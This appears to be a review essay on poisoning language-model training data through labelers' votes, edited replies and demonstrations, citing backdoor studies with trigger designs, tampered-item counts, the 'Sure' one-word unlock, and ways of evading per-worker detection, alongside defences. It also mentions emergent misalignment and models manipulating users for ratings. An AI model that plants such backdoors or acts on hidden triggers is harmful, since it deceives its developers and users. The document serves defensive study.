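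The code result is the most worrying because the model did the harmful thing unaided. However, the code experiment used 2,000 tampered votes, while the first version of the study concludes that a few hundred are enough to shift the model's behaviour.

### Open-ended answers

The results for invented facts are much weaker when the model writes its own answer. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 items had malicious votes, the false claims appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers. The poster reports 11% for the invented animals and 8% for the false news at large training volumes. For comparison, 5,000 votes is nearly as many items as one of Anthropic's regular workers produced in total.

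This is partly because a multiple-choice test is easier for the attacker to succeed on. If a trained model gives the false claim a probability of 0.2% and the particular honest answer on the test a probability of 0.1%, the test counts that as a success for the attacker, although the model would write something else 99.8% of the time. The test question also shows the model the false claim, while an open question requires the model to produce the claim without seeing it first.

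The attack may have worked better for insecure code because it needs only a small change to a program that the model would have written anyway. The model's training data before the attack also included plenty of insecure code, but nothing about wags.

If anything, the scoring slightly favored the attacker. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 1 on how closely it repeated the false claim and on whether it showed a subtler influence. The combined score weighted the first rating 0.7 and the second 0.3, and an answer counted as poisoned at 0.4 or above. Subtle influence alone couldn't reach that threshold, but a loose, partial repetition of the claim could if the second rating was high enough.

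The researchers also changed the training settings for the open-ended tests. To stop the model from collapsing, they cut the learning rate to a fifth and made three passes through the data instead of one. The 65% and the 16% therefore come from models trained in different ways. The models in the multiple-choice tests may also have lost the ability to write normally, which a short knowledge test with fixed answers might not show.

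### Results under DPO

Hillel and colleagues repeated the basic experiments with DPO, using the same model, datasets and tests, and the effects were small, at 11% and 5%. These results suggest that some of the effect survives the change of training method, but most does not. In the abstract on the conference's website, they make the stronger claim that the attack persists under both methods and so doesn't depend on the loss.

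No one seems to have independently replicated the study so far. The nearest evidence comes from a study in which the attacker had more control. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 2.8 and 7 billion parameters with DPO and tampered with 10% of the preference pairs. The attacker wrote both replies, and the preferred one always criticised AI when the subject came up. After training, the models ranked the attacker's preferred reply above the other on 98.7% and 99.6% of the tampered pairs. But when they answered new prompts about AI, they criticised it only 30% and 7% of the time, up from 1% for both before training.

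They suggest this happens because DPO trains only the gap between the probabilities of two replies. A model can widen that gap by making the rejected reply very unlikely, without producing the preferred one often. If so, any attack through DPO pairs will look stronger in a test that asks the model to choose between replies than in normal use, even if the attacker wrote both replies in each pair.

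### What the simulation left out

The LLM Hypnosis researchers used a program to put together the prompts, replies and votes, rather than attacking a working product. Every tampered item had the vote the attacker wanted. In the first version, they trained a single model and covered two invented animals, four headlines and one flaw in code. They acknowledge that the results may depend on the content they chose.

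The model is also small, and the attack might work better or worse on larger models. A stronger model has learned more about the Federal Reserve and might be harder to train to repeat false claims about it, but it might also follow the attacker's prompt more reliably. The GPT-5 figure is evidence only about how reliably a model follows the prompt.

The study also leaves out any filtering. AI companies rarely publish how they choose which votes to train on, and Hillel and colleagues note that existing filters may already reduce the risk. The attack they tested would be fairly easy to spot, because hundreds of prompts have the same structure and the reply repeats text from the prompt. A company could drop votes on replies that repeat text from the prompt, but it would also lose some honest votes, such as those from people who asked the model to correct a paragraph.

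*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends monitoring the votes themselves, including how fast they arrive, whether they come at suspiciously regular intervals, and whether ratings suddenly jump in one region. Nobody appears to have tested these checks against this attack. They are better suited to catching automated accounts than paid labelers, who are supposed to submit ratings at a steady rate all day.

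### Paid tasks that combine the prompt and the rating

Some paid work, such as Anthropic's collection, also has one person write the prompt and judge the replies. A pair of replies is useful to a saboteur only if exactly one contains what they want. This happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a single reply contains it. If 1% of the model's replies contain it, 1,000 prompts produce about 20 useful pairs. If the saboteur's prompts raise that to 50%, they produce about 500.

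A labeler who writes the prompt largely escapes the main restriction on someone who only compares replies. But the experiments suggest that writing the prompt gives much less control than writing the reply, at least for making a model state a new fact. On the multiple-choice test, 200 tampered items had a large effect, and they would be less than 4% of the roughly 5,600 comparisons that a regular Anthropic worker produced. On the open-ended test, even 5,000 tampered items had only a modest effect.

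The study mixed its tampered items with at most 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic's main dataset had about 140,000 comparisons, so 200 tampered items would make up 0.14% of it. The attack might still work at that scale if it depends on the number of tampered items rather than their share, but nobody has tested this.

The attack would probably be weaker against a company that uses RLHF, unless the company reuses its labelers' prompts during reinforcement learning, as Anthropic did. In RLHF the votes would train only a reward model. The language model would almost never produce the false claim in answer to an ordinary question, so there would be little to reinforce.

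A paid labeler is also easier to check than an anonymous user. The company knows who wrote each prompt, and a reviewer sampling this attacker's work would repeatedly find the same two statements.

Having someone else rate the replies would do more. If the prompt asks for one of two statements, either reply follows the instructions, so an honest judge who checked only that would give both a thumbs-up. The average push would then be $\frac{\beta}{4}[p(1-p) - (1-p)p]$, which is zero. A judge who also checked the facts would vote against the false claim and push the model away from it.

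As in red-teaming, the second person could check only some of the items. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* suggests letting outside annotators overrule users' votes to address a different problem, that models learn to manipulate users into giving them good ratings. A company could apply such a veto to prompts where a user or labeler has supplied the words that the model repeats.

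## Writing or editing the preferred reply

Some companies let labelers improve the reply they picked. A dishonest labeler can then type a false claim or a product's name directly into the reply, without having to get the model to produce it.

### How companies collect edited replies

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this task. Labelers held conversations with the models, compared two replies at each turn and rated how much better the preferred one was. Meta then encouraged them to improve the preferred reply, either by editing it or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its own reply. For some prompts this produced three replies, with the edited one always ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Labelers who taught the models to use tools such as a search engine could also edit a message when both options had major problems, and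 the conversation continued from the edited message.

It is unclear whether Meta kept this step. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set and collect values for their models, notes that Llama 4's model card only vaguely mentions combining human data from vendors with synthetic data. Other companies have described similar tasks more recently. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve chatbots that play characters, labelers write a replacement when both replies break the character's description. Scale AI's documentation says that a comparison task can lead into a supervised fine-tuning stage in which someone rewrites the preferred reply.

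In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people wrote feedback on each reply. A separate pool of workers received the most consistent feedback, edited the reply and summarised their changes.

A labeler can also improve a reply without writing any of it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025), labelers highlighted the passages they disliked and gave reasons, and a model then rewrote those passages one at a time. Each rewrite became a preference pair, about five per reply. The labeler chooses what changes, but the model writes the new wording, which the labeler can influence somewhat through an optional comment box. Labelers almost never highlighted exactly the same passages, so a company couldn't find a saboteur by looking for highlights that differ from other labelers'.

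### What an edit does to a preference pair

If a company ranks the edited reply above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, a single item gives three preference pairs. In the earlier example with features for safety, length and brand, suppose the labeler chooses the better reply and edits it only by adding the product's name. The differences $z$ are then

| Preferred reply | Other reply | $z$ (safety, length, brand) |
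|---|---|---|
| Edited | Chosen | (0, 0, 1) |
| Edited | Rejected | (0.6, −0.5, 1) |
| Chosen | Rejected | (0.6, −0.5, 0) |

The labeler has truthfully reported which of the model's replies is better, and training on the pairs still makes the model favour the safer one. But two of the three pairs also raise the brand weight, each by 0.5 at the start of training if $\beta = 1$. The labeler could not have raised it just by choosing between the two original replies.

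When the edited reply is compared with the chosen one, the text they share cancels out, leaving only what the labeler added. The task assumes this addition is an improvement, so nobody judges whether it is.

In a real language model, near-identical replies can cause trouble for DPO. Training can widen the gap between the two probabilities while making both replies less likely. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO training on their small edits sometimes broke down completely. Meta guarded against this problem by adding a second term to the loss:

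$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - 0.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The added term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, scaled to a fifth. If $y_w$ is an edited reply, the model learns to write the labeler's words as well as to prefer them, so the added term probably makes dishonest edits more effective as well as honest edits more useful.

### Adding praise or criticism

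*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack on RLHF that uses no trigger. The attacker adds new preference pairs to a public dataset to make the model praise or criticise a chosen company, group or organisation, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. The attacker isn't a paid labeler, but the tampered replies resemble a dishonest labeler's edits because a language model made them by rewriting replies that people had preferred.

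They added 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, which has about 44,000 pairs, and 3,500 pairs (1%) to a set of about 349,000 pairs based on votes on Reddit answers. Most of the new pairs ranked the attacker's reply above the reply that people had rejected. The others trained the reward model to give lower scores to replies that mentioned the target with the opposite attitude.

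The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the attacker's reply above the reply people originally preferred. Each figure is an average over six targets.

| Dataset | Attacker's goal | Untampered reward model | Tampered reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Praise | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| Anthropic | Criticism | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| Reddit | Praise | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Reddit | Criticism | 67.4% | 88.5% |

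The training data never compared these two kinds of reply directly. Ranking an edited reply above the chosen one would make that comparison, so a labeler's edits might work even better. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% for both datasets, so a developer who checked only that would have noticed nothing.

A labeler who only edits has less control over attitude than this attacker, because they can't easily add a reply with the wrong attitude and mark it as worse. Baumgärtner and colleagues also trained reward models without those extra pairs, and these models almost always preferred a reply that mentioned the target. When both replies mentioned it, though, they picked the one with the wanted attitude only 46% to 78% of the time. The researchers did not train a language model in this version of the test, and supervised fine-tuning on the edited replies might have taught one the attitude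 anyway.

A worker who handled 4% of the 44,000 Anthropic pairs would have about 1,750 items. If each edit counted as two pairs, they would need to tamper with 1,000 of those items, more than half, to supply 2,000 pairs. With half as many tampered pairs in each dataset, the reward model still favoured the attacker's replies 73% to 88% of the time, but it was less sensitive to attitude.

### How later training amplified the effect

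Baumgärtner and colleagues used a simple form of reinforcement learning called best-of-N. It has four steps:

1. The language model, which has already learned to imitate the preferred replies, tampered ones included, writes 32 replies to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring reply to each prompt goes into a new set of demonstrations.
4. The language model trains on that set, and the process starts again.

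Suppose 1% of the model's replies praise the target. Among 32 replies to one prompt, the chance that at least one praises it is $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or about 28%. If the reward model always ranks such a reply first, about 28% of the new demonstrations will contain the praise. If the language model then learns to praise the target at that rate, nearly every prompt in the next round will produce at least one such reply, and almost all of the next demonstrations will contain the praise. If praise didn't affect the reward model's scores, it would pick such a reply 1% of the time, and the share wouldn't grow.

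Real training was slower than this and sometimes failed. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the model's top-ranked reply mentioned the target with the intended attitude.

| Dataset, target and goal | Before best-of-N | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, praise Coca-Cola | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Anthropic, criticise Antifa | 1.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% | 55.7% |
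| Reddit, praise refugees | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| Anthropic, criticise Pfizer | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. The researchers counted a case as a success if it showed a rising trend that reached at least 10%. Praise worked much better than criticism. In ten of the twelve praise cases, more than 93% of replies praised the target after three rounds.

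Success depends on the starting rate and on how strongly the reward model prefers the attacker's replies, since a reply has to outscore 31 others. In all but one of the successful cases, the reward model scored the attacker's replies above the originals at least 82.8% of the time.

The strongest attacks would be hard to hide. A chatbot that mentions Coca-Cola in almost every answer would be withdrawn quickly, and the researchers say the attack is sometimes over-aggressive. They suggest that an attacker could target only certain prompts, but they did not test this.

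Meta's training of Llama 3 had the same components. In each of six rounds, Meta sampled 10 to 30 replies to each prompt from its labelers' work, picked the best with a reward model trained partly on labelers' edited replies, and trained Llama 3 on the replies it picked. Nobody seems to have tested whether a few dishonest edits would influence a model trained on a dataset of that size, but if they did instill a preference, the repeated rounds could have strengthened it.

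One defence is to train the reward model on data from a different source than the language model's. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank the tampered language model's replies, it picked few that mentioned the target unless most of the replies already did. A company could use edited replies to train only one of the two models.

### Rewriting replies and reversing choices

*PoisonBench*, an academic paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, tested two attacks, both of which added a trigger to the prompt. The attack described earlier, which lowered helpfulness and truthfulness, reversed the choice on 5% of pairs without rewriting the replies. The other rewrote the preferred reply to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration.

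For the rewriting attack, the researchers tampered with about 4,800 (3%) of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's full set. GPT-4o-mini lightly revised the preferred replies so that the name fitted in naturally. The researchers then trained the same 22 models and measured success by how much more often a model mentioned the name when the trigger was present than a model trained on clean data did.

Averaged over the four names, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B, with a median of about 21. It also varied widely by name within a single model. For Llama 3 8B, it was 86 points for Trump but only 6 for Tesla. The researchers suggest that names a clean model already mentions are easier to insert. That fits Llama 3 but not Qwen-1.5-14B, where Starbucks worked best although the clean model never mentioned it in 8,552 replies.

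The trigger explains some of the low scores. It was a short, common question. When the researchers replaced it with phrases that didn't fit the conversation, the result for Llama 3 and Tesla rose from 6 points to between 85 and 97. A labeler who only edits replies can't add a trigger, but Meta's labelers also wrote the prompts.

### The relation with the poisoning rate

The *PoisonBench* researchers varied the poisoning rate of the rewriting attack from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relation, meaning that each equal step in the rate multiplies the number of mentions by the same factor. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, their formula is

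$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of replies that mention Tesla when the trigger is present, $r$ is the poisoning rate as a fraction, and the logarithm is the natural one. Each additional half a percentage point, about 800 pairs, doubles the mentions. Without tampering, the formula gives 0.06%. It gives 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of tampered data can substantially change a model's behaviour, but for this example the formula predicts that the first 1,600 edits would add a mention to only about two replies in a thousand, and that most of the damage would come from the last few thousand. That would reassure a company worried about a single labeler, but the formula isn't precise enough to rely on. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, it predicts 6.5% at a poisoning rate of 3%, a tenth of what the researchers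 measured in their main experiment. They also used only one dataset size, so the results can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned examples.

### Why the two attacks can't be ranked

For Llama 3 8B, the rewriting attack increased the share of replies that mention a name by 42.5 percentage points on average. The attack that reversed choices lowered the helpfulness score from a public reward model by 48.0 points. These numbers aren't directly comparable because they have different units, and because the first can approach 100 but the second can't exceed the clean model's score of about 64.

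The attacks also used different data. The researchers reversed about 3,100 choices in UltraFeedback, picking the pairs by their recorded quality scores, but they chose the 4,800 pairs to rewrite at random from Anthropic's dataset. Rewriting was meant to teach the model a new behaviour, mentioning Starbucks, while reversing choices was meant only to make its replies less helpful.

A model's resistance to one attack also doesn't predict its resistance to the other. Rewritten replies barely affected Yi-1.5-9B, but its helpfulness score fell by 49 points when the attacker reversed choices. A fair test would use the same prompts, number of tampered pairs and goal for both attacks, but no such experiment appears to have been published. The closest is Hillel and colleagues' comparison of an attacker who wrote the replies with one who could only prompt and vote.

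### The training stage matters more than the model

An appendix to *PoisonBench* compares the rewriting attack during supervised fine-tuning with the same attack during DPO, on three of the models. The figures are again percentage-point increases in mentions, averaged over the four names.

| Model | Tampering during DPO | Tampering during supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 3.6 | 86.4 |
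| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 81.9 | 96.7 |

The models differed greatly under DPO, but all three were highly vulnerable during supervised fine-tuning. Phi-2 looks almost immune under DPO but mentions the name in nearly nine out of ten replies after supervised fine-tuning. A likely reason is that DPO only has to make the edited reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

An edited reply is therefore much more dangerous if the company also uses it as a demonstration, as Scale AI describes. Meta drew most of its demonstrations from the models' own replies, which limits this risk, although its additional loss term increases it. The appendix doesn't specify whether the preference data used after the tampered fine-tuning was clean.

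### What a reviewer can find

When a labeler edits a reply, the company has both versions and can see exactly which words the labeler added. This makes an edit easier to inspect than a reversed choice, which looks like honest disagreement and leaves almost nothing to examine.

The simplest check is to count how often each name appears. Before tampering, "Starbucks" appeared in 38 of the 160,800 preferred replies in Anthropic's data. The attack in *PoisonBench* added it to about 4,800 more. Even a much smaller attack would stand out if the company counted names separately for each worker. Someone who handled 4% of the data would normally have one or two preferred replies that mention Starbucks, so 100 would be very hard to explain. Meta has similarly looked for overused phrases and excessive emojis, and removed or rebalanced them.

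Length is another clue, since the rewritten replies averaged about 67 words, a third more than the originals. Length would be less useful for computer code, because honest editors in *HelpSteer3* lengthened code replies by 782 characters on average, compared with 34 for general questions.

Filters that look at overall quality or similarity would probably do worse. A public reward model scored the rewritten replies about the same as the originals. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their tampered replies closely resembled the ones people had preferred, in wording and meaning, and concluded that clustering or anomaly detection would not catch them. But they were considering public datasets, where the writer of each reply may be unknown. A company that knows which worker made each edit can look for a pattern across that worker's edits, even if each one looks harmless.

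Reversed choices can also be detected. *PoisonBench* tested a filter that keeps only the 10% of pairs with the best instruction-following scores. It reduced the fall in Llama 3's helpfulness from 48 points to 8, presumably because many of the replies that the attacker had marked as preferred were visibly worse. The filter discards 90% of the data, and *PoisonBench* does not report trying it on rewritten replies.

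Counting names also won't reveal a change of opinion, so somebody would have to read the edits. Honest mistakes will make sabotage harder to spot. In the early work on *HelpSteer3*, editors often ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing, and the team ended up with 3,274 replies that had both a bad edit and a later, good one. An edit that departs from the instructions is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. A reviewer should compare the two versions of the reply instead of relying on the editor's summary, which is the editor's own account of the work.

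A company could also show both versions to another labeler, without saying which is which, instead of assuming that the edit is an improvement. As with leading prompts, if that labeler has no opinion about the added name, their choices would mostly cancel out. The company would also have to keep the tampered reply out of the demonstrations, because supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to copy it regardless of which version the second labeler preferred.

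Finding the tampered text also makes the damage easier to repair. *PoisonBench* reports on a tampered Llama 3 model that mentioned Trump in 7,397 of 8,552 test replies. After the model was trained to avoid the tampered replies, the mentions fell to zero. This method needs the tampered items, which a company can collect by searching for the name once it knows what the attacker added.

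## Demonstrations: writing the whole example

A labeler who writes a demonstration supplies the whole answer, and often the prompt, whereas one who edits a reply starts from the model's text. An edited reply in a preference pair is also compared with another reply, but training on a demonstration directly raises the probability of the labeler's answer, without a rejected reply or a reward model.

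### Why training pushes hardest on unlikely text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the loss on a demonstration is a sum with one term for each token of the labeler's answer:

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the model gives the labeler's next token a probability of $p$, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$, so the push is greatest for text the model would almost never write. By contrast, in the earlier example with two possible replies, the average push from a prompt and a vote was $\frac{\beta}{2}p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ does. With $\beta = 1$ and a false reply that the model gives 1% of the time, one demonstration pushes the model towards that reply about 200 times as hard as one prompt with a vote.

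Honest demonstrations on the same subject weaken the attack but don't cancel it. If a share $q$ of the demonstrations for a question give a false answer and the rest give the true one, the loss is lowest when the model gives the false answer with probability $q$. A labeler who wrote a tenth of the demonstrations could therefore get the false answer into roughly a tenth of the replies, whereas flipping a tenth of the labels in a set of comparisons only narrows the model's preference for the better reply. If the malicious labeler's prompts contain a trigger that no honest labeler uses, $q$ is 1 for those prompts.

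### An early result with about 100 examples

Wan, Wallace and colleagues at UC Berkeley ran an influential early test in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned T5 models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten text classification datasets, such as reviews and comments, using about 500 examples from each. Before training, they added 20 to 400 tampered examples to five of the datasets. In the main attack, each one was a hostile text that mentioned James Bond and carried a positive label.

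After training on data that included 100 tampered examples, about 2% of the total, a 3-billion-parameter model labeled 92.8% of hostile texts about James Bond as positive. The texts came from thirteen datasets it had not trained on. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not suffer. Larger models were more vulnerable, and the 3-billion-parameter model mislabeled over twice as many of the James Bond texts as the smallest model did.

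The attack also worked when every label was correct, though less well. With 100 correctly labeled positive texts about James Bond, the model misclassified 55.6% of hostile texts about him, and with 400 it misclassified 77.6%. A reviewer who checks only the labels would find nothing wrong with these examples.

The researchers chose their examples with a scoring method that relied on a similar model. In a separate comparison with 100 wrongly labeled examples, randomly chosen examples did better than those chosen by score on new sentiment datasets (83.8% against 69.2%) but worse on new toxicity datasets (37.7% against 70.7%). An ordinary labeler could therefore achieve much of the effect by choosing examples at random.

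The number of tasks that contained tampered examples mattered more. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model fail at any task whenever the trigger appeared. When they put 756 tampered examples into just two training tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points that an untampered model lost. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. A labeler who receives only one kind of work would find it hard to plant a behaviour that appears in every task.

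These models are old, and most of the answers were labels of a word or two, so the experiment gives little evidence of how many examples it takes to change a chatbot's long answers.

### The count matters more than the share

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that directly in the fine-tuning part of their study. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses harmful requests, and tried to make it comply whenever a request ended with a trigger. Their training data had three parts:

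- ordinary harmless questions with good answers
- harmful questions without the trigger, followed by refusals
- harmful questions with the trigger, followed by harmful answers

The experiments always used equal numbers of refusals and tampered items. The amount of honest data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 items, with five runs per setting. The models were tested on harmful questions that were not in the training data, and training questions that looked similar to the test questions were removed.

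The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of tampered items. The researchers fitted a formula to their results:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the number of tampered demonstrations. Each additional tampered demonstration shrinks the exponent by 14%, so $n$ soon has little effect. By this formula, the attack reaches an 80% success rate with about 30 tampered demonstrations among 1,000 items, 32 among 10,000 and 34 among 100,000.

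Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. In a test where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, it took 50 to 90 tampered items to pass 80% success, again with 1,000 to 100,000 items in total. The formula they fitted to these runs, $(2/n)^{0.9^k}$, gives only 32 to 37. The 0.9 is probably rounded, since 0.94 would give 54 to 63. They warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula, so the measured range is the better guide.

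The number of tampered items an attacker needs also depends on the developer's training settings. In a test with 1,000 items, lowering the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker wouldn't know this setting in advance.

The poisoned Llama model behaved normally without the trigger. One version, trained on 100 tampered items among 1,000, refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger and 93% of those with a similar phrase. But fine-tuning damaged the model in ways unrelated to the attack. On an easy science test, its score fell from 95% to 75%, and a model fine-tuned without tampered items fell to 50%. A company would not release either model, so the experiment is a simplified version of real training.

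Another weakness is that the honest data included few refusals, because the researchers matched them in number to the tampered items. A real dataset might contain thousands. Sanderson and colleagues used a dataset with 4,500 refusals, replaced 90 of them with harmful answers, and added a trigger to the corresponding requests. The attack then succeeded on over 90% of new harmful questions with the trigger, while the model still refused almost all requests without it. That success rate is close to the upper end of the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though refusals outnumbered tampered items by almost fifty to one.

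Attacks with other goals seem to follow the same pattern. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested tampered items meant to make a model leak its other training data. With 100 such items, the share of data that the models repeated almost word for word stayed between 6% and 7.5% as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 items.

### When honest data strengthens the attack

More honest data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models to name birds. In 600 tampered examples, the request began with the name Michael and the answer was a bird name that fell out of use after the 1830s. Models trained on these alone wrote like someone from the 19th century in at most 10% of their answers to general questions from "Michael". When the researchers added 20,000 honest examples, with other names and modern bird names,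 the share rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma 3 4B. The share stayed low for questions from anyone else.

The proposed explanation is that the tampered examples always combine the task and the trigger, so the model can't learn from them which one explains the odd answers. It tends to associate the odd answers with the task, and they then don't carry over to other questions. Honest examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't produce odd answers, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. Unrelated honest data alone did not have this effect.

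The attack still needed a minimum number of tampered examples. With 100 instead of 600, and the same total, Gemma's share was only 7.7%. The result matters mainly for detection. A company could test a suspicious worker's submissions by training a small model on them alone and find nothing, even though the same submissions would plant a backdoor in a model trained on the full dataset.

### How many days of work

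The time this would take one contractor depends on how long a demonstration takes to write. The table is for a contractor who works eight hours a day and writes both the prompt and the answer. It uses the 50 to 90 items that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed. In the last column, the contractor tampers with only one item in ten.

| Time per demonstration | Items per day | Days for 50 items | Days for 90 items | Days for 90 items, one in ten tampered |
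|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 32 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 28 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 56 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 6.3 | 11.3 | 113 |

One person could therefore write enough tampered demonstrations in one or two weeks, or in one to six months if most of their work is honest. No other format lets a labeler plant a behaviour with nearly as little work. In Anthropic's red-team task, a labeler would have needed to tamper with more items than an average regular worker produced.

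If OpenAI's 40 or so labelers had shared InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations equally, each would have written about 318. Tampering with 50 to 90 demonstrations would then affect 16% to 28% of one labeler's work, but only 0.4% to 0.7% of the dataset.

However, tampered demonstrations are much easier to recognise than flipped labels. A single reviewer can spot a harmful answer where the instructions call for a refusal. If a reviewer read 16 of this worker's 318 answers at random, the chance of seeing at least one tampered answer would be about 94% if 50 were tampered and over 99% if 90 were. The low counts in these experiments are based on the assumption that nobody checks the answers.

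### How little text is enough

An attacker doesn't always need to write harmful text. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, considered an attacker, such as a contractor or annotator, who never writes a harmful answer. Each tampered item paired a harmful request ending in an arbitrary trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure". As in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the data also included an equal number of harmful requests answered with refusals, along with ordinary instructions.

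They trained two Llama models, of 1 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 items and tested them on 100 new harmful requests that the original model had refused. With about 50 tampered items, the models began nearly every answer with "Sure" when the request contained the trigger. In 60% to 80% of cases they went on to write the harmful answer, although the training data contained no such answers. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The size of the dataset and the choice of trigger word made little difference.

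The likely reason is that a model chooses each token based on the ones before it. It learned how to answer such requests from its original training text, and safety training taught it to begin with a refusal. Once it has begun by agreeing, it naturally continues with a full answer. Tan and colleagues describe the word as a gate, but they did not examine the model's internals to confirm this.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to answer "Sure", but it stopped after that word, so almost none of its answers were harmful. Tan and colleagues suggest that its stronger safety training separates agreeing to a request from answering it. They tested only these three models, so it is unclear how newer ones would behave.

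The attack was weaker when the training data contained no harmful requests. The models needed about 150 tampered items to learn the one-word answer reliably. The 1-billion-parameter model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it.

The amount a labeler has to write depends on what the model can already do. One word may be enough to unlock something that safety training suppresses. But a labeler who wants to teach a claim that appears nowhere else, such as a false fact about an invented animal, has to write it out.

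One-word answers would look odd in paid work, where the company expects a full reply. Tan and colleagues recommend searching for different prompts that share a one-word answer, and for words that keep appearing at the end of prompts. Both searches take little compute.

### Why one study found no general backdoor

Rando and Tramèr's findings seem to contradict these results. To check whether reinforcement learning was necessary for their trigger-word attack, they also trained LLaMA-2 7B with supervised fine-tuning alone. Even when 5% or 10% of the red-team data had been tampered with, the trigger did not make the model harmful on new prompts and subjects. The table compares their test with the two in which a backdoor did appear.

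| | Rando and Tramèr | Souly and colleagues | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA-2 7B, without safety training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with safety training | Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models |
| Tampered items | About 2,130 to 4,250 | About 30 for 80% success | 90 |
| Tampered answers | Replies that a worker had rejected as more harmful | Harmful answers that GPT-4o had checked | Harmful answers in place of refusals |
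| Honest answers to harmful requests | Replies that a worker had preferred | Refusals | Refusals |
| Measure of success | Average score from a clean reward model | Share of answers that GPT-4o judged compliant | Share of answers that the researchers judged harmful |
| Backdoor on new requests | No | Yes | Yes |

The number of items can't explain the difference, since Rando and Tramèr used far more. Safety training before the attack can't explain it either, at least on its own, because the pipeline Sanderson and colleagues describe starts from a model that has only learned to predict text.

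The tampered answers are the most likely cause. Rando and Tramèr took their tampered answers from Anthropic's comparisons, where the more harmful of two replies is often not very harmful. Sanderson and colleagues print one such pair, where a user asks how to attack a politician and both replies are evasive. Swapping them does not teach the model to comply. The clean replies in Anthropic's data are also inconsistent, whereas the other two experiments contrast clear refusals with clear compliance.

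This would also explain why reinforcement learning succeeded on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning copies the typical tampered reply, which is mild. A reward model can learn from thousands of mild examples that more harm is better when the trigger appears. Reinforcement learning then searches for replies that score higher than those in the data.

The success measure may have played a part, since an average score can hide a minority of very harmful replies. A fair test would keep the model and prompts the same and change only the tampered answers, but no one seems to have published one.

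If the explanation is right, the studies don't conflict. The labeler in Rando and Tramèr's attack never wrote the answers that the model learned to copy. Their result suggests that turning a labeler's choices into demonstrations gives the labeler much less control than letting the labeler write the demonstrations.

### Bad advice with broad effects

Demonstrations can also change a model's general behaviour, without a trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

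*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and found the same effect with bad advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers tested each model on 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Subtle errors are also harder for reviewers to spot and look like honest mistakes.

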